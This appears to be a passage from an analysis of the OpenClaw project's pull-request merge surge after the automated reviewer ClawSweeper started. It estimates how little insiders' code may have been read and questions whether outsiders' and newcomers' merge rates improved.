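Automated review helped with the queue of outsiders' pull requests, especially by closing those nobody needed to read. But most of the growth in merges probably came from insiders, and it is unclear how closely anyone read their code. On 16 October the project merged 992 pull requests, which would have taken 165 hours to read at ten minutes each. For the 32 maintainers active on 25 May, that would be more than five hours each, on top of their other work. The team has grown since then, but it seems unlikely that a person read every change closely.

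### Outsiders' chances since the surge

Nobody appears to have published a merge rate for outsiders since the surge, and the high overall rate is weak evidence of what it might be. Suppose that while the project prepared version 2.0, maintainers opened 15,500 pull requests and merged 15,000 of them, while outsiders opened 10,000 and had 1,000 merged. The overall merge rate would be 63%, but the rate for outsiders would be 10%, about the same as in February.

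Newcomers' position does not seem to have improved much. Version 2.0 included 569 first-time contributors, or about 81 a week. In February, by Bathija's figures, the project merged at least 130 pull requests a week from first-timers, assuming they submitted 48% of all pull requests and 8.2% of theirs were merged. The two counts may define newcomers differently, and fewer people may have been trying by the summer, when interest in OpenClaw had cooled. Still, total merges had risen about sevenfold since February, with no sign of a similar rise among newcomers.

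GitHub's public data could settle this because it shows whether each pull request's author is a member of the project. A researcher could compare the monthly merge rate for outsiders' pull requests before and after ClawSweeper started, excluding those still awaiting a decision. The count of merged pull requests should include outsiders' changes that maintainers rewrote and merged under their own names.
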